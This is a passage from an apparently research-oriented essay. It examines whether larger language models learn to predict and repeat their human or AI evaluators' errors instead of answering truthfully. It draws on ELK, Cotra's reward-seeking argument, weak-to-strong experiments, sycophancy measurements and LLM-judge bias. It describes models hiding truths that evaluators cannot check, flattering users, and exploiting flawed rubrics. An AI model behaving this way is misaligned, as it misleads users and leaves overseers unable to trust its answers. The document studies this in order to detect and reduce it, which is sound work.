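HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here ω is what the evaluator observes, s is a possible course of events, O(s) is what the evaluator would observe if s happened, and P gives the evaluator's probabilities. The answer depends on the real world only through ω, so two courses of events that look identical on camera get the same answer, even if the diamond is safe in one and missing in the other.

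### The steps of the argument

1. Developers train a model on tasks that require a detailed picture of the world, and use evaluators' judgements as part of the training signal.
2. That signal records what the evaluators thought was right. Whenever they are right, the truthful policy and the evaluator policy give the same answer.
3. As a model becomes more capable, its picture of the world includes the evaluators in more detail, along with their mistakes.
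4. If the model can predict some of those mistakes, the evaluator policy fits the training signal better.
5. If the evaluators make no mistakes, both policies fit equally well and the model's inductive bias decides. The evaluator policy may be the simpler one.
6. A capable model is therefore likely to learn the evaluator policy, which gives misleading answers to questions that the evaluators cannot check.

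Christiano gives the reasons in steps 4 and 5. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, relies mainly on step 4. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model by rewarding it for behaviour that people rate highly. If the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s and the model had discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would have earned more reward by hiding the discovery. Cotra's argument assumes that the company builds the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions. Her conclusions about models seeking reward as a goal need further assumptions.

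### Why a weak model may be unable to predict the evaluator

Cotra places systems on a spectrum of situational awareness, meaning how well a system can make predictions about itself, its training and the people who control it. Video game characters have none. GPT-3 could state that OpenAI had trained it, but could not consistently predict text about its own design and training. Cotra expected a model able to do scientific research to understand its evaluators at least as well as a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grading. Such a model would have read about machine learning and received a great deal of human feedback.

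In an example from Christiano, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is partly hidden. The wrong label favours the evaluator policy only if the model detects the hidden chair and can predict that the person will miss it. A model that misses the chair too gives the same wrong answer under either policy. A model that detects the chair but cannot predict the person's mistake can match the wrong label only by memorising it.

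However, some evaluator errors are easy to predict. If the prompt states the evaluator's opinion and the evaluator rewards agreement, a small model can learn to repeat that opinion without representing anything else about the evaluator. The argument about capability therefore applies best to errors that depend on what evaluators overlook or misunderstand.

### Labels with predictable errors

Steps 4 and 5 describe different problems, although people often merge them. Labels with predictable errors are not ambiguous, because the two policies give different answers to some training questions and the evaluator policy better fits the labels on those questions. Both policies fit error-free labels equally well.

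Suppose 10,000 labels include 300 predictable errors, and each policy gives 99% probability to the answer it selects and 1% to the alternative. The two policies do equally well on the correct labels. On each error, the evaluator policy gives the recorded label 99% and the truthful policy gives it 1%, so the truthful policy's loss is higher by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 300 errors, the difference is about 1,380 nats.

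The next table assumes that the model's inductive bias favours the truthful policy by 100 nats, an invented figure.

| Predictable errors in 10,000 labels | Extra loss of the truthful policy | Which policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | Truthful, by 100 nats |
| 3 | 14 nats | Truthful, by 86 nats |
| 300 | 1,380 nats | Evaluator, by 1,280 nats |

The number of labels matters as well as the error rate. As in Marty and colleagues' calculation, the two policies tie when the extra loss equals the fixed head start, which here takes about 720 labels at an error rate of 3% and about 72,000 at 0.03%. Christiano makes the general point that even a small advantage in fit wins in a large enough dataset. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the evaluator policy more likely, even if the model stays the same size.

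In MSGS, the disambiguating examples moved models away from the proxy, whereas here they are errors that move the model towards it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if a truthful reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, which means less than one error on average. This limit is stricter than necessary if the model is initially strongly biased towards the truthful policy. If it has no initial bias, a single predictable error is enough to shift it towards the proxy.

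A large network might also fit the errors by memorising them, without learning to predict the evaluator. Sagawa and colleagues' large networks memorised the few blond men in their training data and kept using gender as a cue for hair colour. A large truthful model could memorise 300 wrong labels and answer truthfully everywhere else. In that case, adding parameters without changing the pretraining data would make the model less likely to learn to predict the evaluator. None of the main sources for the argument examines this possibility in detail.

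### Clean labels

Adding more clean labels makes no difference. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that the model has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling the questioner what the questioner thinks is true. Developers can get close to clean labels by asking only questions that people answer reliably, which Christiano calls the naive training strategy.

Even labels without factual errors can favour modelling the evaluator. In the comments on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a reader pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a model that has to reproduce people's exact text needs to learn how they think. Christiano proposes having evaluators compare two answers instead of training the model to imitate answers, and correcting the model only when its answer is unambiguously worse. He adds that this still has many problems.

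### Which policy is simpler as the model grows

When labels are clean, the comparison depends only on the prior odds between the two policies. Christiano argues that these favour the evaluator policy because both policies need the same picture of the world, and a good enough picture already includes the evaluators. The evaluator policy then only has to locate one item in the picture, what people write in the training set, while the truthful policy needs many rules for translating the picture into language. In his illustration, the picture takes a trillion bits to describe, the truthful policy adds 10,000 bits and the evaluator policy adds 1,000. The odds would then favour the evaluator policy by 2^9,000 to 1. These numbers are made up, and the odds depend entirely on the difference between the bits each policy adds.

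Christiano also sketches a way to close the gap. The model would learn both policies, which would take 11,000 bits, and training would require them to agree on reliable questions. This requirement would rule out most possible accounts of how people use language, because few of them would have people answering correctly. If that reduced the total by 10,000 bits, it would leave 1,000, the same as for the evaluator policy alone. At best, the proposal would remove the bias towards the evaluator policy without creating one towards the truth. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them.

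*Eliciting latent knowledge* does not assume that the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people. If it can't, the evaluator policy has to describe both everything people believe about how the world works and how they draw conclusions from evidence, while the truthful policy only has to map each human concept to something in the predictor. The truthful policy is probably simpler if the predictor's model of the world is small and resembles ours.

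As the predictor grows, the description of human reasoning stays the same length, but the translation can keep getting longer, so the comparison between them can change. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. A predictor that represents solid objects needs only a short translation. One that represents molecules, atoms or physical fields may need a much longer one.

Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In their version, people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and infer objects that stay still, flicker or move. The predictor tracks every cell, so a truthful reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells for each type of object. A glider, a small moving pattern, fits in a 3 by 3 square, so 9 bits can record which of its cells are alive. A pattern that fills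 a 100 by 100 square could take up to 10,000 bits. People could still describe either object as something that moves diagonally at a certain speed, and the length of that description hardly depends on the number of cells. So simulating people becomes simpler than translating when the patterns are large enough.

Other considerations favour the truthful policy. The physical world has finite complexity, so translation cannot keep getting longer forever, and Christiano and colleagues call their example with layers of physics unrealistic. Larger models may also organise information in ways that are closer to human concepts. Larger networks increasingly agree on which images and captions belong together, which is some evidence for this, though it comes from ordinary scenes that people already understand. Christiano and colleagues think models might instead become harder to understand as they surpass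 human abilities.

Computing time may also favour the truthful policy. To answer a question, the evaluator policy has to reconstruct a person's whole reasoning about the video, while the truthful policy may be able to look up something the predictor has already worked out. The time this saves could grow with the size of the predictor. But if the training questions are easy for people, simulating their reasoning takes a small, fixed amount of work, and even a simple lookup could be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ parts. Christiano and colleagues find this counterargument less damaging than those against their earlier ideas, and leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could give the truthful policy a lasting speed advantage.

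They also considered favouring reporters that read only the early stages of the predictor's calculation, because a predictor usually works out that a robber has taken the diamond before it works out whether a person watching the video will find out. But if the robber disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice, the prediction that people will see nothing wrong comes before the prediction of the theft. A reporter that stopped there would report that the diamond was safe.

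These arguments show that the evaluator policy could be simpler or faster, but they don't show how likely this is. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail, because they want a method that works however models turn out. Predicting what a typical large model will learn requires different evidence.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that honesty is more natural to learn. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope that training will find a simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into language. Christiano had the impression that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about AI safety expect something like this, while many safety researchers doubt it.

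Optimists can also point to pretraining. A pretrained language model has already learned to put information into words, so the truthful policy may require far fewer than 10,000 additional bits. But the pretraining text also includes statements by people who are sincerely mistaken, and the model has to predict those too. Pretraining therefore probably reduces the additional bits that both policies require, and the argument does not establish which one benefits more.

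A second reply is that developers can improve the evaluators. Christiano proposes using a more elaborate process, with more recordings and help from AI systems, to find questions that ordinary evaluators get wrong. Adding those questions to the training data with correct labels would rule out a model that predicts the ordinary evaluators, but not one that predicts the elaborate process, although that might be more complicated to learn. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the diamond, in which a trusted person tries to fool the other viewers and then writes the labels. A reporter that simulated the most careful possible human viewer could match these labels but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

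Cotra considers a sequence of evaluators in the *Appendices* to her essay. The model would answer questions from 3rd graders while 6th graders judged its honesty, then answer 6th graders while 9th graders judged, and so on, in the hope that it would learn to be honest with everyone. She argues that a capable model could work out who the best available evaluators were and answer as if they were always judging. This assumes training would produce that strategy. If the best evaluators made very few predictable errors, the model's initial preference could still decide the outcome, as in the case with three errors above.

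Developers can also look for the errors directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest using influence functions to find the few training examples that push a model towards the evaluator policy, then checking or discarding them. This works only if the model would favour the truthful policy without those examples.

The third reply is that people's errors may be too irregular to learn. Only predictable errors give the evaluator policy an advantage. If the model can predict only 30 of the 300 errors in the example, the advantage falls from about 1,380 nats to about 138, which is close to the invented head start of 100. Using many evaluators with different beliefs could make errors harder to predict. Cotra agrees that this could reduce manipulative answers but expects a capable model to infer from context what kind of person is judging. Nearly everyone also shares some weaknesses, such as a liking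 for flattery.

### What the argument predicts at each scale

The argument depends on what a model can do, so it predicts that adding parameters or pretraining data will change what the model learns only if this increases the relevant abilities. The number of evaluator labels has a separate effect.

| What the model can do | Trained on labels with predictable errors | Trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
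| Neither find the truth nor predict the evaluator's errors | Guesses, or follows easy cues such as an opinion in the prompt | Guesses, or follows easy cues |
| Find the truth, but not predict the errors | Mostly truthful answers | Mostly truthful answers |
| Find the truth and predict the errors | Repeats the errors, more reliably as the number of labels grows | Depends on which policy is simpler |
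| Find truths that the evaluator cannot check | Gives the answer that the evaluator would accept | Depends on which policy is simpler for a model with this much more knowledge than the evaluator |

If the labels contain predictable errors, the share of truthful answers should therefore rise as larger models learn to find the truth, then fall once they can predict the evaluator. If the errors are easy to predict, models could learn to predict the evaluator before they learn to find the truth, and the share would fall early.

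To test this, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same questions, using labels whose errors follow a known rule, and then ask new questions on which that rule gives a wrong answer. They would need two control tasks, one to check that each model can find the right answers and another to check that it can predict the evaluator's wrong ones. If a model passed both controls and still answered truthfully after training on hundreds of predictable errors, step 4 would be in doubt. Researchers could also train on clean labels and compare the models that pass both controls. If truthful answers became less common with scale, that would support the claim that the evaluator policy becomes simpler as models grow, while an increase would support the reply that honesty is the more natural generalization.

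Researchers can simulate questions that evaluators cannot check by giving evaluators less information than the researchers have. Christiano thought in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that researchers could already learn a lot from such experiments on the models of the time, but Cotra thought in 2022 that models lacked the creativity and situational awareness for most experiments to change her mind. She would shift her view if researchers repeatedly showed that a model had an ability, designed a reward that favoured using it, and correctly predicted which other behaviour the model would learn instead. In her example, a model that can recognise red gets a reward for approaching red objects, and researchers correctly predict that it will approach purple ones.

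## Evidence on whether larger models imitate the evaluator's errors

It is hard to test directly what a model learns from evaluators who know less than it does, because researchers usually share the evaluators' blind spots. Researchers can instead use a small language model as the evaluator and, if they have the correct answers, count how many of its errors a larger model repeats.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

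Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this experiment at OpenAI. Their models had the same general design and pretraining data as GPT-4, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. None had any instruction tuning, so differences between sizes cannot come from that. Each run had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and recorded its answers to new questions. These answers, including the mistakes, are the weak labels.
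2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that learned only to predict the supervisor's labels would match the supervisor's accuracy and have a PGR of 0.

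| Task | Typical PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Above 20% even for the widest gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

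Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, so they were not simply copying them. The falling PGR in chess does not prove that larger students copy more, because the best possible score also rises with size, which increases the denominator. The last task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results.

### Repeated errors and the size of the student

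PGR does not show which mistakes a student makes. For yes-or-no questions, let w be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its correct labels that the student matches, and e the share of its wrong labels that the student matches. Then

accuracy = w·a + (1 − w)(1 − e)

agreement with the supervisor = w·a + (1 − w)·e.

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of examples, and the student is right on 95% of those. If the student repeats 60% of the supervisor's errors and corrects the rest, its accuracy is 78.5% and it agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time. If it repeats only 40%, its accuracy is 84.5% and it agrees 78.5% of the time. A student that is always right agrees with the supervisor 70% of the time, so any agreement above 70% means that the student repeats some errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's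 accuracy.

They also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less often, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, because training rewarded every student for matching the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The same trend appeared when they measured the loss instead of counting matching answers.

Part of this decline would occur even if no student imitated its supervisor. Two models can make the same mistake independently, and a larger student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it shares fewer with a fixed supervisor. A better measure of imitation would exclude the errors that a student trained on correct labels also makes.

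The decline is also compatible with the argument that capable models learn to predict the evaluator, because these students may have been able to find the truth but not to predict the supervisor's mistakes. The main experiments had no control task to test whether they could predict those mistakes. In smaller experiments with different kinds of label error, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, which supports the claim that predictable errors matter most.

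Longer training increased imitation of the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the yes-or-no tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which more labels of the same quality favour the evaluator policy.

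The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the student model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers. On a sample of the yes-or-no tasks, the probe's accuracy rose from 72% on the original model to 78% after they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract, although the model still gave some of the supervisor's wrong answers.

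### The confidence loss and the limits of the analogy

Burns and colleagues reduced imitation by adding a second loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when it differs from the label. If the weak label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the ordinary loss pushes that probability down, while the confidence term pushes it up. When the label comes from a supervisor's mistake, this makes the student less likely to learn the mistake.

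With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the yes-or-no tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, and in a few settings they matched the correct answers more often than they matched their training labels. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. It also had little effect or hurt performance on some tasks, including ones where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

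The confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, so it helps when pretraining has led the student to favour true answers. It would probably not help a student that started out predicting what the evaluator believes.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate their evaluators more easily than these students did. Pretraining on human text gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but little at predicting the mistakes of a small language model. Larger students imitated less, but this trend could therefore reverse when the evaluators are human.

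They also point out that the pretraining text probably contained questions like those in their tasks, with good answers, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit. They partly checked this with image models that had seen no labels in pretraining. When trained on labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, these models did much better than AlexNet. This makes it less likely that leaked answers fully explain the results, but it doesn't show how well a model can predict human mistakes.

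Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong design with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. They wanted to know whether the student's gain depends on how similar its errors are to the supervisor's. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so they corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

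For multiple-choice questions with m options, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. With four options and both p₁ and p₂ at 0.9, chance agreement is 0.813, so an observed agreement of 0.90 gives a similarity of 0.46. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, the same observed agreement gives a similarity of 0.85, because the models must be choosing the same wrong answers.

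Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning the supervisor knows some things the student does not. In Burns and colleagues' picture, by contrast, the supervisor only needs to bring out what the student already knows. Both mechanisms could contribute, and the correlation alone does not show how much each does. It does mean that a student's improvement over its supervisor depends on more than how much imitation it avoided.

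### Sycophancy in pretrained and tuned models

A model can most easily predict a user's opinion when the user has just stated it. Sycophancy is agreeing with that opinion whether or not it is right. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophancy increased with model size in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human feedback did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

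In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM models on the same three sets of questions, which cover politics, philosophy and research on language processing. These questions have no agreed answers, and when the researchers removed the user's opinion, the models did not favor the options that had matched it. The share of answers that repeated the user's view rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion.

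These PaLM models had been pretrained but not trained on evaluators' ratings, so the increase cannot come from learning to please an evaluator. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. If so, the trend shows a growing ability to predict people's answers. The argument depends on that ability, but training on ratings will not necessarily teach a model that has it to give the answer people expect instead of the true one.

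Instruction tuning had a larger effect than the first increase in size. It made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's view 26.0% more often. Wei and colleagues think the tuning data may not have distinguished between a user's instructions and opinions.

Another test used 2,500 false claims about addition, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user opinion, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly all of these claims. When the user agreed with the claim, models of every size tended to agree too, so the test shows no clear trend with size. Unlike the opinion questions, it measures whether a model can reject a false claim on its own, and it shows that a model that can do so may still agree with the user.

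Wei and colleagues then created examples in which a user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added a user who agreed or disagreed at random. The correct answer depended only on the claim, so the examples distinguish the rule "say what is true" from the rule "say what the user thinks". The researchers removed claims that the model got wrong when the prompt gave no opinion, because a model that does not know whether a claim is true cannot learn from it that the answer depends on the truth.

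After 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning, models repeated the user's view on the opinion questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Models with 62 billion parameters or more became nearly perfect at judging the addition claims, whether or not the user gave an opinion, although the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model instead agreed with every false claim. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had passed the filter partly by guessing and did not know which claims were true. Larger models were more sycophantic on the opinion questions but also easier to correct.

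### Comparing released models

Later measurements across companies do not continue the upward trend seen in PaLM. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user described a decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. Another model counted the arguments for and against that choice in each reply.

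All the models gave more arguments supporting someone's choice than opposing it. The earliest few were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as neutral, which may have hidden some differences between models. Supporting a choice also differs from agreeing with a false statement, because the choice may have no right answer. Release date is a poor measure of model size, because companies release small models alongside large ones.

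An audit of successive models from one company has fewer differences to account for. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement to eight Gemini models from Google. A judge model scored the replies from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. The researcher used each prompt with no added instructions, with a direct instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer reasoning procedure. In the table, Pro is the larger model and Flash the smaller one:

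| Gemini generation | All variants, no added instructions | Pro, average of all conditions | Flash, average of all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90 | No Pro model | 1.43 |
| 2.5 | 2.64 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 3.0 | 2.01 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

Sycophancy rose sharply in one generation and then fell almost to its previous level. The larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one in generation 2.5 and slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0. If size alone drove sycophancy, the order should not have changed. The direct instruction reduced the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any difference between model sizes or generations.

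A serious weakness of these scores is that the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test, and it got the lowest average score. Keough had DeepSeek V3, from another company, score some of the same replies. DeepSeek's scores were about half a point lower in all three generations, so favouritism towards the newest models probably does not explain the pattern. But the judge's scores correlated at only 0.23 with ratings from a small human panel, mostly the researcher's family, so the 0.07-point gap between Pro and Flash in generation 3.0 is too small to mean much.

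Differences between companies are much larger. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how often 14 models from five companies agreed with a user when the claim called for correction or doubt. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The wide range across models suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal, although the comparison does not separate those choices from model size.

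### How often people's ratings reward agreement

The argument about predicting the evaluator assumes that evaluators make predictable errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for one such error, a preference for agreeable responses, in three datasets in which people chose between language model responses. They calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public dataset), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

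Much of this preference was reasonable, because people also preferred agreement when the user was right. It was an error when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the response that agreed less. So this error is predictable in some datasets but not in others, and a larger model trained on Chatbot Arena would gain more from learning it than one trained on Community Alignment.

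These measurements describe only the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on those labels, so the measurements do not show how much of the preference a model would learn or whether a larger model would learn more of it.

### When models evaluate other models

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators, so errors that several models share matter more. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

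Judges generally gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this is deserved because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Larger judges were usually less affected. The adjusted correlation was 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the Llama 3.1 judges, it was 0.65 with 8 billion parameters and 0.45 with 70 billion. It was 0.65 for both Gemma judges.

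Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of widely used models become more similar as the models become more capable. This is compatible with the finding that larger students share fewer of a weak supervisor's errors, because Burns and colleagues enlarged the student and kept the supervisor the same, while Goel and colleagues compared pairs in which both models improve. The trend cannot be attributed to size alone, because the most capable models also tend to be the newest and may have learned from much the same text or from one another's outputs.

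Shared errors reduce the benefit of using a second judge. Suppose two judges each make mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions. Both are wrong on 1% of the questions if their mistakes are independent, but on 5.5% if their similarity is 0.5. A developer who keeps only the labels that both judges agree on would therefore keep more than five times as many wrong labels as with independent judges.

Imitation is also harder to detect when the student and its judge make the same mistake, because the student then gives the same answer under the truthful policy and the evaluator policy, as in the hidden chair example.

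A judge's instructions can also contain an error that lets a model earn a higher score without doing the task better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on each of 20 such rubrics, and on 20 opposite rubrics that played down the same values.

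After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the rubrics that emphasised the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so the models learned the rubrics' error gradually. A small, consistent error in the evaluator was enough to change the models' behaviour, as expected from the argument.

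However, the researchers deliberately chose values likely to reward sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. They also trained only one size of model. Their results show that longer training on a flawed rubric increases the effect, but they don't show whether a model with more parameters would learn the flaw faster or more slowly.

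## What larger models infer about values from ambiguous fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning examples also carry information, often ambiguous, about values such as how careful or honest a model should be. A user who always picks the assistant that is both careful and formal may want care, formality or both. Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule about writing code and a broad rule about harming people.

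### Choices that fit both a value and a trait

The closest counterpart to MSGS for values is *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It showed language models 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI products. The chosen product always combined the same moral value with the same superficial trait, and the rejected one combined a different value with the opposite trait. For instance, the user might always prefer a product that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a product that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that promotes justice but uses formal language.

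The score, called the Deep Value Generalization Rate, is the share of predictions that follow the value, so 0.5 means no preference. Nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored significantly below 0.5. The average barely changed with the number of examples, from 0.31 with five to 0.30 with 40. Bayes' rule predicts this for ambiguous examples.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asks for the deeper value | Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning |
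|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The smaller model followed the value more often in three of the five comparisons within a model family, and the average gap was 0.07. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to make models generalize by deep values. Their results fit that view, but the gaps are small and vary in direction, and newer systems have since overtaken all nine models.

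The models scored low partly because they had difficulty working out which value explained the choices. When told which values were at stake, they matched products to values accurately. Asking them to follow the deeper value without naming it raised the average score only to 0.33. Having them reason in writing lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their explanations kept mentioning the superficial traits.

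These scores do not show a preference for surface cues in the MSGS sense. In one example, the "shallow" trait is whether a legal tool adapts to its user or always works the same way. A model has to understand the description to detect this trait, which is shallow only because people attach little moral weight to it. Guessing that the user cares about the trait is also not clearly a mistake, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model should not always predict the choice that matches the value. Models also followed some values more often than others, with tradition at 51%, universalism at 42%, and fidelity and self-improvement lowest.

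### Conflicting facts in different styles

The benchmark puts its examples in the prompt, so the models' weights don't change. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied a related preference during fine-tuning. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, including different birth dates and universities. Five short biographies in one style, such as a newspaper style, gave one set, and five in another, such as a social media style, gave the other.

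After fine-tuning, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to two short statements, one for each version of a fact. The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the version from a given style had the higher probability, so 50 means no preference. These are the scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Style | Competing style | Score for the first style |
|---|---|---|
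| Newspapers | Novels | 63.9 |
| Scientific reports | Novels | 61.8 |
| Newspapers | Social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Newspapers | Scientific reports | 50.3 |

The model might have favoured newspaper facts only because the test statements resembled newspaper text. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the statements in the style of a novel. The score for newspapers against novels was still 64.8.

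They then compared Pythia models of different sizes on newspapers against social media, and the preference for newspapers grew with the number of parameters. Since the Pythia models share their pretraining text, the growth comes from the larger networks and the compute used to train them. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 77.3, while Llama 2 scored 60.7 at nearly the same size, so the pretraining text or method also matters a great deal.

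Li and colleagues propose that models learn in pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with other text, and then favour those kinds when facts conflict. To test this, they attached invented newspaper names to the biographies and varied how many neutral biographies supported each group of newspapers. The preference score was close to 50 when the groups had equal support, but otherwise the model favoured the better-supported group, even for people about whom there was no supporting evidence. Changing the support could also cancel or reverse the model's existing preferences.

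The model therefore prefers newspapers because it has learned to expect text in that style to be reliable. This partly agrees with the MSGS results, where more pretraining also gave models better expectations about which features matter. But agreement with other text is only a proxy for truth, and a larger model would also rely on it more strongly where most of its training text is wrong.

### Accidental correlations in Tülu 3

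Neither of these experiments shows whether a larger model is better at ignoring a correlation that its developers never intended, but the comparison of Tülu 3 at three sizes tests this more directly. Murray and colleagues measured each unintended habit by adding its trigger to ordinary prompts and counting how much more often the behaviour appeared. In one case, they translated simple questions from English into Malay, and the model's answers became much shorter. The other two habits were leaving out the introduction to code when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and using a certain format for maths solutions when the problem came with a character's backstory.

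The habits persisted at all three sizes without a clear pattern, probably because the correlations are real in the fine-tuning data. For instance, more than 100,000 examples pair a two-part maths problem with an answer that ends with a phrase expressing hope that the solution is correct. Among prompts with that numbered structure, 93% of the answers include the phrase. Learning this correlation lowers training loss at any model size, so extra capacity doesn't favour a different rule. More pretraining text can make a better rule easier to find, but that rule still wouldn't fit these labels.

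Models can also generalize from much weaker signals. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples teach Tülu 3 that its developer is Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. Later stages of training strengthened some of the 8-billion-parameter model's habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

### Narrow harmful training that spreads

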